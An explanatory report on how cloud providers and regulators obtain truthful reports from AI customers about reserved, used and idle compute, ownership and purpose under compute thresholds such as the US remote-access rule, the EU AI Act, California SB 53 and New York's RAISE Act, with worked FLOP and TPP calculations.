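# Getting cloud customers to report their computing truthfully under legal thresholds

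## What cloud customers know about their computing that providers do not

Cloud computing means paying another company, the provider, to use computers in a data centre over a network instead of buying and housing them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rent a lot of computing because the chips they need are expensive and a new data centre takes years to build. Over the past few years, several governments have set legal thresholds for the amount of AI computing above which someone must file a report, notify an authority or get a licence.

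Applying a legal threshold to rented computing requires information from both the provider and the customer. The provider has its contracts, bills and meter readings, while the customer knows what it plans to do next month, what it has rented from other companies and on whose behalf it is working. The provider can usually learn these things only by asking, and the customer may have reasons to distort the answer.

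### Measuring computing work

People in the field use "compute" for both the machinery and the amount of work it does. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's speed the speedometer reading. The relevant chips are mostly GPUs, graphics processors that are good at doing many calculations at once.

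AI companies use their compute mainly for training and inference. In training, a developer runs a large body of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but according to the same article, a widely used system can, over time, use several orders of magnitude more compute for inference than it took to train.

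Chips rarely work at their top speed for long, because they wait for data from memory or from other chips on the network. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a job achieves over a period, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Even the largest developers can be near the bottom of that range. The Information reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was achieving about 11% utilisation across some 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. The figure came from a person who had seen an internal memo, and outsiders usually seem to learn such numbers through leaks like this.

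Utilisation has a large effect on any count of compute. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips could do at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation they do about 10^24, and at 11% they do less than a third of that. The provider sends the same invoice either way. Even at 11% utilisation, a chip may be busy every hour of the day.

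### From chip maker to the customer's clients

Several companies usually stand between a chip's maker and its end user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few big distributors that supply smaller resellers scattered around the world. A data centre operator then installs the chips and supplies the power, cooling and network links.

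The operator may rent capacity directly to an AI developer or through a reseller. San Francisco Compute, for example, vets data centres and rents out their computing. Its customers range from small startups to Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, so a chip designer can also be a renter. The reseller supplies the customer, meaning whoever has contracted for the capacity, and the customer serves its own clients.

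Providers know less about how their computing is used with each step down the supply chain, as a 2026 lease illustrates. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre built for xAI, to the rival developer Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* put it at more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts. Anthropic, which is both SpaceX's customer and a supplier to others, said it would use the capacity mainly to relieve usage limits on its Claude models, for subscribers and for developers who build products on them. SpaceX can count the chips and read the power meter, but it has no need to deal with those developers or with the people who use their products.

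### Six things a customer can report

A customer can report four quantities to its provider. Declared need is its forecast of the compute it will use, reserved capacity is what it has contracted for, actual use is the work the chips did, and idle capacity is what it reserved and paid for but did not use. The purpose of the work and the customer's ultimate owner, the person or company that ultimately controls it, also matter.

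| Item | What the provider can see | What only the customer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Declared need | Orders, past bills, the type and number of chips requested | Its plans and budget, and whether it has placed the same order elsewhere |
| Reserved capacity | Its own contract, exactly | Reservations with other providers, and chips it owns |
| Actual use | Chip-hours billed, power drawn, traffic between machines | What each job did, and work done elsewhere |
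| Idle capacity | Power and traffic falling to resting levels | Whether the gap is a pause, a reserve for busy periods or a lasting surplus |
| Purpose | The size and layout of the cluster, and the pattern of activity on it | The model or product the work is for |
| Ultimate owner | Names, addresses, payment details, public company records | Who gives the instructions, and for whom it is acting |

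Some of the information that providers hold about customers is more reliable than the rest. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviews what providers collect, based on conversations with them and their published privacy policies. It concludes that a customer would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data, such as the hardware it rented and for how many hours. It rates power and network readings as somewhat less reliable, since a customer can change how its job runs, although this would probably slow the job. It rates identity details such as names and addresses as the least reliable, because customers can fake many of them. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data, and they deliberately design their services that way.

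A provider can establish the size of a customer's work more easily than its purpose. Heim and colleagues describe a rented cluster as a budget of compute, which the customer can use for one big training run, several small ones or serving a finished model. The contract could be the same in all three cases. Activity on the machines gives the provider clues, but only the customer knows the intention behind it.

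Nobody can check a customer's declared need when the customer declares it, because it concerns future use. A developer may reserve chips for a training run and then drop the run because an early experiment failed. In the provider's records, this looks the same as a customer who deliberately ordered too much, so a wrong forecast is only weak evidence that the customer lied.

Computing that a customer does elsewhere also affects every quantity in the table. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that billing records cover only each provider's own business and leave out machines that a company runs on its own premises. A customer that uses three providers and its own servers may be the only party able to work out its total, and even the customer may not have added it up.

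### Reasons to misreport that have nothing to do with law

Even without legal thresholds, customers would have reasons to misstate most of these items. The best-known reason is scarcity. Hindustan Times reported that in October 2026 established suppliers were demanding multiyear contracts with bigger down payments, and that the price of an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip under a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. A customer who expects to wait months for chips, and to pay more for them later, benefits from asking early and asking for more than they need.

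Many rented chips appear to do little work as a result. The software vendor Cast AI measured average GPU utilisation of 5% across tens of thousands of computing clusters on the three big American clouds, according to TechRadar's *Billions are being poured into AI hardware that sits unused*. Cast AI said that long waiting times encourage customers to hoard GPUs, and that hoarding worsens the shortage. The company sells tools for reducing this waste, so it benefits from a low figure, and the clusters it measures may not resemble those of a leading AI developer.

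A survey by people with less at stake points the same way. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), reported on three rounds of polling by VentureBeat between July and September 2026, with 385 respondents from organisations of at least 100 people. Of these respondents, 79% said their GPUs stood idle at least half the time. Among those with low use, 70% still planned to add, expand or change computing platforms within a year. Hoarding is at most part of the explanation. Most of the firms with idle chips and plans to buy were looking at public clouds and at paid access to other companies' models, which their own hardware could not replace, and some deliberately kept spare chips for busy periods. Idle capacity by itself therefore does not show that a customer lied about its needs.

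These respondents admitted to idle chips when talking to a pollster, who could not take the chips away. People have more reason to hide idle chips from someone who controls the supply. benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój*, a Polish account of reporting by The Information, describes researchers at AI companies who inflate their GPU utilisation figures so that nobody reassigns their chips to another team. Their fear is reasonable. Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. These cases come from inside companies, and there is less evidence of customers doing the same to an outside provider. Customers have a similar motive, though, because a provider with a waiting list would probably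 sooner offer its next batch of chips to a customer who is visibly using the last one.

Scarcity can end quickly, and customers' incentives then reverse. By late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. In the same publication's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers said that some AI startups seemed to have committed to more servers than they could use. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reported that one well-known startup had begun reselling its surplus although it was earning tens of millions of dollars a month, but also cited price indices showing that rents were fairly steady overall. A customer with surplus servers may understate its future needs in order to renegotiate, or hide idle chips to avoid alarming investors. If it sublets them, it becomes a reseller,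 and the original provider may be hosting a user it doesn't know about.

Customers who are hiding nothing illegal can still have commercial reasons to be vague when they report the purpose and ownership of their computing. Anthropic rents computing at Colossus 1 from a provider tied to a direct competitor. A customer in that position would reveal its plans to a rival if it described its next training run in detail. A reseller has reason to withhold its clients' names because the provider could approach them directly.

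### Rules that make the truth the best answer

Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if each party does best under it by telling the truth. For example, if booking a restaurant table is free, a group that might be four or eight people will book for eight. Suppose instead that the restaurant takes a deposit for each seat, returns it for each guest who turns up, and seats nobody beyond the number booked. A group of four that books eight seats now loses four deposits, and a group of eight that books four seats has four people who can't be seated. The group does best by giving its true number, and the restaurant does not have to trust it.

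The down payments that cloud providers demand serve part of the deposit's purpose, because they make an inflated forecast expensive. But a customer who fears a shortage enough will pay and hoard anyway. The restaurant's rule also depends on empty chairs being easy to see, whereas providers can detect idle chips only up to a point. The rule doesn't reveal who the guests are or why they are dining together, either. Purpose and ownership have no natural price that a provider could put in a contract, so getting honest answers about them requires other methods, such as checks on the answers and penalties for false ones.

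### The provider as go-between

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have long required banks to establish who their clients are. Microsoft's Brad Smith called for something similar in AI, and Egan and Heim (2023) developed the idea into a proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to make providers verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute, keep records on them and report those who fit a high-risk profile. They contrasted this with controls on chip sales, arguing that a government cannot recall a chip once it has gone abroad, whereas a provider can cut off rented access at any moment and already knows how much each customer is using. They proposed a threshold in total operations because providers bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. The conversion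 is only as accurate as the assumed utilisation, as the invented rental above shows.

Heim and colleagues widened the role the following year, proposing that providers keep records, verify what customers say, help protect AI models from theft and, in some cases, enforce the rules by withdrawing access. Record keeping and verification bear most directly on truthful reporting. Record keeping only requires a provider to store data it already collects for billing and maintenance and hand it over when the law requires, while verification requires it to actively check customers' claims.

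Heim and colleagues give the example of a developer who tells its cloud provider that it used its compute on several small models rather than one large model that the law would cover. The provider compares this account with the activity on its machines and flags any mismatch for investigation. The provider could report to regulators only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so regulators would not need to see everything. Heim and colleagues present this as a conceptual model and say it is not a finished policy. It also depends on the provider's honesty, which is less certain when the provider and developer are partners or the same firm.

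The US government has since adopted parts of the idea, dropped them and adopted them again. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, but President Trump revoked it on taking office. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule requires hardware suppliers to ask whether the customers of certain foreign data centres have owners or headquarters in China or other listed countries, and that a data centre's refusal or inability to answer counts as a warning sign.

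## The laws that set compute thresholds, and whom they oblige

What a provider needs to ask a customer depends on which law applies to the rental. The remote-access rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers advanced chips in data centres outside the United States, and the duty depends on who gets the computing. Most other compute laws cover whoever trains a very large AI model, and the duty depends on how much computation the training took. One rental can fall under both kinds of law. If a Chinese-owned developer rents a few thousand GPUs in Malaysia, trains a model on them and offers it in Europe, the data centre may need an American licence and the developer may have to notify the European Commission.

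A compliance lead can sort most rentals by finding out where the chips are, where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, who the customer works for, and whether the customer is training a large model. The provider depends on the customer for all of this information except the location of the chips.

| Law | Number | What it counts | Who must act | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
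| US remote-access control, § 744.24 | More than 12 million aggregate TPP | Speed of the chips that companies from listed countries can use at foreign data centres | Chip and server suppliers; data centre operators if the use changes later | Before the shipment or change of use; by 17 February 2027 for services older than the rule | No shipment or service without a licence; fines |
| US control of 2023, § 744.23(a)(3), as BIS now reads it | More than 50% of a data centre's compute | Share that a company from a listed country uses remotely | Chip and server suppliers | Before the shipment | No shipment without a licence; fines |
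| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Cumulative training compute | Model developers | Within two weeks of reaching the number, or of knowing that the model will reach it | Extra safety duties; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Training compute, including later fine-tuning | Model developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | At or before a model's release; within 15 days of a critical safety incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
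| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Training compute | Large model developers | From January 2027; within 72 hours of a safety incident | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP or more | Cumulative training compute | AI companies | Since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | An order to correct the fault, then a fine of up to 30 million won |

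In the EU law, "provider" means the company that develops a model, so the duties the law places on providers do not apply to a company just because it sells cloud computing.

### The American rule on remote access

Since 2023, Chinese companies have been unable to lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they apparently could rent time on the same chips abroad. National Law Review (2026) links this gap to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of such chips. BIS closed the gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication on 19 November 2026. Even after that, BIS accepted comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the term.

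Section 744.24 of the export regulations now requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier has "knowledge" that the centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. BIS lists the 22 embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran, as Country Group D:5.

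TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's speed. It is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. National Law Review estimates that 758 H100s would cross the threshold, as would 334 of the newer B200 chips, or five racks of 72 B200s each.

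WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have let exporters ship a customer more than twice as much each year without a licence. However, that allowance applied to chips shipped to a customer, while the new threshold applies to the capacity that restricted companies can use, so a foreign data centre with 10,000 H100s and no restricted users stays below it.

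An operator with several sites may have to count them together. Under the rule, data centres are "linked" if physical or digital networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies run many of their sites roughly this way, so a restricted customer with 400 H100s in each of two countries could exceed the threshold.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not settle whether two unrelated restricted customers count together. BIS's explanation refers to access for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. If two Chinese-owned customers each rent 400 H100s from the same centre, each has about 6.3 million TPP and together they have about 12.7 million. A cautious provider would add them up, and the law firm advises companies to document whatever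 method they choose.

A lawful shipment can also lead to a violation years later. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and then starts serving restricted ones above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, although no chip has moved. WilmerHale explains that the duty then falls on whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and that American-owned operators abroad get no exemption. BIS can also notify a company in writing that it needs a licence for a particular customer or destination, so a provider below 12 million TPP may still need one.

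### The older test of who uses most of a data centre

Another American control uses a share of a data centre's compute instead of a fixed amount. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips anywhere "for" a restricted company, even one located elsewhere. The remote-access rule explains the word "for". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now holds that it covers cases in which a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or is the data centre's exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of its total compute.

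A rental can meet one test without meeting the other. In a small foreign centre with 200 H100s, a restricted customer that uses 60% of the compute is far below 12 million TPP but over the 50% threshold. In a centre with 10,000 H100s, a restricted customer renting 1,000 of them uses only a tenth of the capacity but has access to almost 16 million TPP. A provider therefore has to run both tests, and the share test requires a compute figure for the whole data centre as well as for the customer.

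BIS says its reading of the 2023 control is what the control always meant, and it advises companies that violated the control to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. This position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. In May 2026, BIS was still telling bona fide data centre operators in its guidance that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". A company that relied on this advice is now under pressure to report itself for conduct it had some reason to think was lawful.

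BIS had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. Congress did not pass it, and WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the new rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. A court may narrow the rule, but a provider that waits for such a ruling before complying risks violating the rule in the meantime.

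### What suppliers and data centres have to find out

American export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask. Under a note to § 744.24, BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about the foreign data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to hand it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any of the centre's customers, directly or indirectly. National Law Review describes this as due diligence two layers deep, since the supplier checks the data centre, which checks its customers.

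The checks cover more than the conditions that trigger the licence requirement. A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in Singapore is not restricted, but a large Chinese shareholder might still control it. Holland & Knight reads the note as extending "ultimate parent" from ownership to control. A provider that records only where its customers' parent companies are registered would miss that kind of control.

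If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier is presumed to have known of the restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that could once protect its clients' privacy by saying nothing may therefore find that nobody will sell it chips. Jones Day notes that when a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must still tell the recipient that the recipient will have to get one to serve restricted companies above the threshold later.

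BIS's explanation extends the licence duty to cases where the supplier knows that an unrestricted customer is using the data centre to train AI models for a restricted company, to help train them, or to provide models to it. Taken literally, "providing" could cover a Japanese software firm that serves a model to clients in Shanghai. The operator of a foreign data centre might therefore have to ask its customers who uses their products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information, and that customers may also need to change their terms with their own clients.

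### Exceptions, deadlines and penalties

The rule has one exclusion based on purpose. A data centre may exceed the threshold without a licence if it provides the restricted company with computing only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The definition covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and leaves out any system that generates new content. The arrangement must also be reported to BIS online, which WilmerHale says is the exporter's responsibility. A cluster that ranks videos by day and trains a chatbot at night does not meet the definition, but the contract would not show the chatbot training.

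Data centres that already served restricted companies on a significant scale before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that filing an application by then is not enough. BIS reviews applications case by case and has not defined "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably had the 12 million TPP threshold in mind. After the deadline, an unlicensed centre may "face future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a company that must keep buying new chips.

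Some summaries mention monthly reports, which belong to a different part of the rule. BIS now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. It exempts recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the supplier reports each month. According to a second National Law Review article (2026), the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are due by the first business day of the following month. The reports record where chips went but not how much computing anyone later rented on them.

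BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports two recent fines in ordinary export cases. Applied Materials, a maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for unlicensed shipments worth about $126 million, which is the legal maximum of twice the transaction's value. The German company Bosch, which had reported itself and cooperated, paid about $36 million on shipments worth about $72 million. The cases differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much self-reporting reduces a fine. It is also unclear how BIS would value a "transfer" in which a data centre only changed its customers, and the value of the chips could be many times the rent.

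The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States because, according to National Law Review, chips installed there have never left the country and so have not been exported. A Chinese-owned company can rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without triggering any duty under § 744.24, but the same rental in Malaysia needs a licence. A provider may therefore ask its customers quite different questions at two of its sites.

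### Laws that count the compute used in training

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The law classes such a model as having systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate and test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

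Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can tell before training ends that they will cross the threshold, because large training runs take a lot of planning and the compute is allocated in advance. A reservation with a cloud provider may therefore be good evidence of when a developer knew.

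The developer may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its performance on tests or its number of business users. It can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, so a compliance lead should check the current figure.

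California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have started training a model and have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on it, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report on a model when they release it and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

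New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's model but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions on how advanced the technology is and how widely it could do harm. Companies that meet these criteria must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report to the science ministry on how they do it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to matter much to a company that can afford such a training run.

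Illinois legislators and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, have also used a threshold of 10^26. Who is obliged and when the duty begins can change even if the number does not, so anyone planning around either measure will need its latest text and status.

### Earlier American attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set thresholds for both training compute and cluster capacity. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also called for reports on any single-site cluster able to do 10^20 operations per second, which at 16-bit precision is more than 130 times the capacity set by the 12 million TPP threshold.

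The Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies in January 2024, under the same order and an earlier one that Trump signed in January 2021. American providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The reporting duty that Biden's order called for would have covered large models that could help with malicious hacking. Revoking that order removed only part of the proposal's legal basis, but the department appears never to have issued a final rule. The proposal would have covered American data centres, which the new remote-access rule leaves out.

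The AI Diffusion Rule would have brought training compute into export control as well. It required a licence to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The November 2026 rule formally repealed that control. The remaining American export controls on AI computing are based on the number and speed of chips.

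### Capacity made available and operations accumulated

A threshold on computing speed and one on total operations apply very differently to the same rental. Suppose a customer rents 758 H100s, just enough to pass 12 million TPP. Together they can do about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the customer would need a little over a year to accumulate 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years for 10^26. A restricted company renting the same chips in Malaysia would need a licence before the first day of use. If it used them without one, it would be in violation even if it returned them after a month, having done less than 10^24 FLOP.

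Idle chips also count differently under the remote-access rule than under training thresholds. The remote-access rule covers access, so a chip that a restricted customer has reserved and left idle presumably counts as much as a busy one. An idle chip adds nothing to a training total, so a customer near a training threshold has a reason to describe its chips as idle. A restricted customer gains nothing by doing so and would do better to have reserved fewer chips.

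The laws also differ in who holds the information required. Under § 744.24, the provider can calculate the quantity from its own contracts and the makers' specifications, at least for its own sites, but it relies on customers to disclose ownership and identify the clients behind them. Under the training laws, ownership hardly matters, but the quantity is hard to determine because a developer may have trained partly on its own machines or with another provider. The same customer might therefore answer one set of questions readily and evade the other.

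Legal duties can depend on forecasts. The American licence duty covers a data centre that "will provide" access, the EU's notice period can begin when the developer knows it will cross the threshold, and California's definition includes a developer's intentions. A customer's declared need can therefore show that a legal duty has begun. This gives a customer near a threshold a reason to forecast low or vaguely, whatever the provider charges for a wrong forecast.

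The laws also differ in whom they oblige to act. The EU, California, New York and South Korea place the duty on the developer, who is the cloud provider's customer. If the developer tells its provider nothing, the provider has usually broken none of these laws, and the regulator has to catch the developer. Providers usually hold useful evidence but are not required to look at it. Heim and colleagues propose that providers verify what customers tell them. This would fill the gap, but a contract or a new law would have to require it.

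Under the remote-access rule, by contrast, the supplier and the data centre need the licence and risk the fine, while the customer holds the facts that decide whether they need one. American export law also forbids causing or aiding a violation, so in principle a customer that lies about its owner can be punished too. In practice, BIS can more easily punish a chip supplier with offices in the United States than a shell company in a third country. That is probably why BIS works through suppliers, which have to demand answers from data centres, which in turn have to demand them from customers.

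### Whether compute measures the danger

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that more compute means more risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that this relationship is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and algorithms let smaller models match older, larger ones. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's output, or improve a finished model by letting it use tools or spend longer on each answer, which adds little or nothing to its training compute. A fixed threshold therefore catches harmless large models and misses capable small ones, and both errors get worse as methods improve. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change as the field does and combine compute with other measures.

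The 2023 executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower than its general one for models trained on biological data, where even a small model might do serious harm.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can check it, and it rises with capability well enough to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They argue that regulators should use the threshold to decide whom to examine, then use the examination to decide what the developer has to do. On this view, it is tolerable for a harmless model to exceed the threshold, because its developer only has to do some paperwork.

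The defence of compute thresholds as a filter fits the EU's law fairly well, since crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the developer can contest. The defence is weaker for models below the threshold, because a filter does nothing about the models it lets through. The Commission can designate smaller models, but only if somebody notices them, and California's law has no equivalent power. If crossing the threshold brings costly duties, some developers will also aim just under it, making compute a worse indicator of risk than it was before the law existed.

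The remote-access rule faces a different form of the objection. BIS says it is concerned about computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models", which might serve military or intelligence purposes. A country's access to chips measures this fairly directly, because it limits how many models the country's companies can train or run, and efficient algorithms make each chip more valuable to them. But 758 H100s would need a decade to reach the training totals in the Californian law, so the threshold will also catch many companies doing modest commercial work. Crossing it stops the shipment or service until a licence is granted, so the recommender exclusion and the case-by-case review have to separate these companies from the ones that concern BIS. Both depend on what customers say about their purpose.

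## Counting reserved, used and idle compute against a threshold

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, but none of the legal thresholds uses that unit. For the American remote-access rule, a provider can convert chip-hours into aggregate TPP with one multiplication, using figures it already has. It needs the customer's help to convert them into FLOP for the training laws.

### Counting from the hardware

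The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate their training compute by any sound method and describe two. The hardware-based method uses this formula:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose a customer rents 2,048 H100 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) to train a model. Each chip has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so together they could do at most 1.75 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run uses 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU threshold of 10^25. It would cross the threshold above about 57% utilisation.

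The provider's contract states the number of chips and the length of the rental, and Nvidia publishes the peak speed. Only the customer can measure utilisation well, by comparing the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the system processes each second with the number it could process at full speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation in language model training at 20% to 60%. At those rates, the 100-day run would use between 3.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider cannot tell from the contract alone whether the customer will cross the threshold.

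Even the European Commission has to guess at utilisation when it estimates compute from outside. In one worked example, it took a language model developer's published figure of 370,000 H100-hours, assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With the utilisation range that Erben and colleagues give, the same chip-hours could amount to between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Idle time makes this calculation easy to get wrong. Say the customer leaves its chips idle for 20 of the 100 days and runs them at 50% for the other 80. Multiplying 50% by 80 days, or the 40% average by all 100 days, gives the correct total of 7.0 × 10^24. Multiplying 50% by 100 days overstates the total by a quarter, and multiplying 40% by 80 days understates it by a fifth. Customers will make both errors if a form asks for "utilisation" without saying over what period. When the number of chips changes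 during a run, the Commission tells developers to apply the formula to each stretch separately and add up the results.

The number format also affects the count. Chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts all operations equally at any precision. If the customer trained in 8-bit for the full 100 days, the peak output would double to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run would cross the threshold at about 29% utilisation. TPP would stay the same, since halving the bits cancels the doubled speed. The provider cannot learn the format from the contract, so it has to ask the customer. According to Erben and colleagues, 16-bit is the industry standard, at least in public, while 8-bit training is showing promise.

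Erben and colleagues report that developers cannot currently measure utilisation separately for two processes running on one GPU. A customer that trains one model while serving another on the same chips has to move one job elsewhere or accept a total that includes both.

### Counting from the model

The other method ignores the chips and starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

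Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each training token, a model does roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to calculate the adjustments. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 11.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the 100-day run at 40% utilisation. Developers must count a token again each time it is used in training. One model in the Commission's examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion tokens.

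The formula is rough but works well for ordinary language models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from it and 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation, a difference of about 6%. The formula needs adjusting for very long texts and for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the developer counts only the active parameters.

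| Input | Method | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Hardware | Provider, from its contract |
| Hours rented | Hardware | Provider, from its bills |
| Hours spent on this model | Hardware | Customer |
| Peak speed | Hardware | Chip maker, for each number format |
| Number format | Hardware | Customer |
| Utilisation | Hardware | Customer; the provider can estimate it roughly |
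| Active parameters | Model | Customer |
| Training tokens | Model | Customer |

A customer may be reluctant to give its provider the last two because they reveal how it builds its models. Erben and colleagues consider utilisation less sensitive, which is one reason they favour the hardware method for regulation. But the hardware method lumps together everything the chips did. The model-based method lets a developer assign operations to particular training techniques, but it misses any computing the developer forgets to list.

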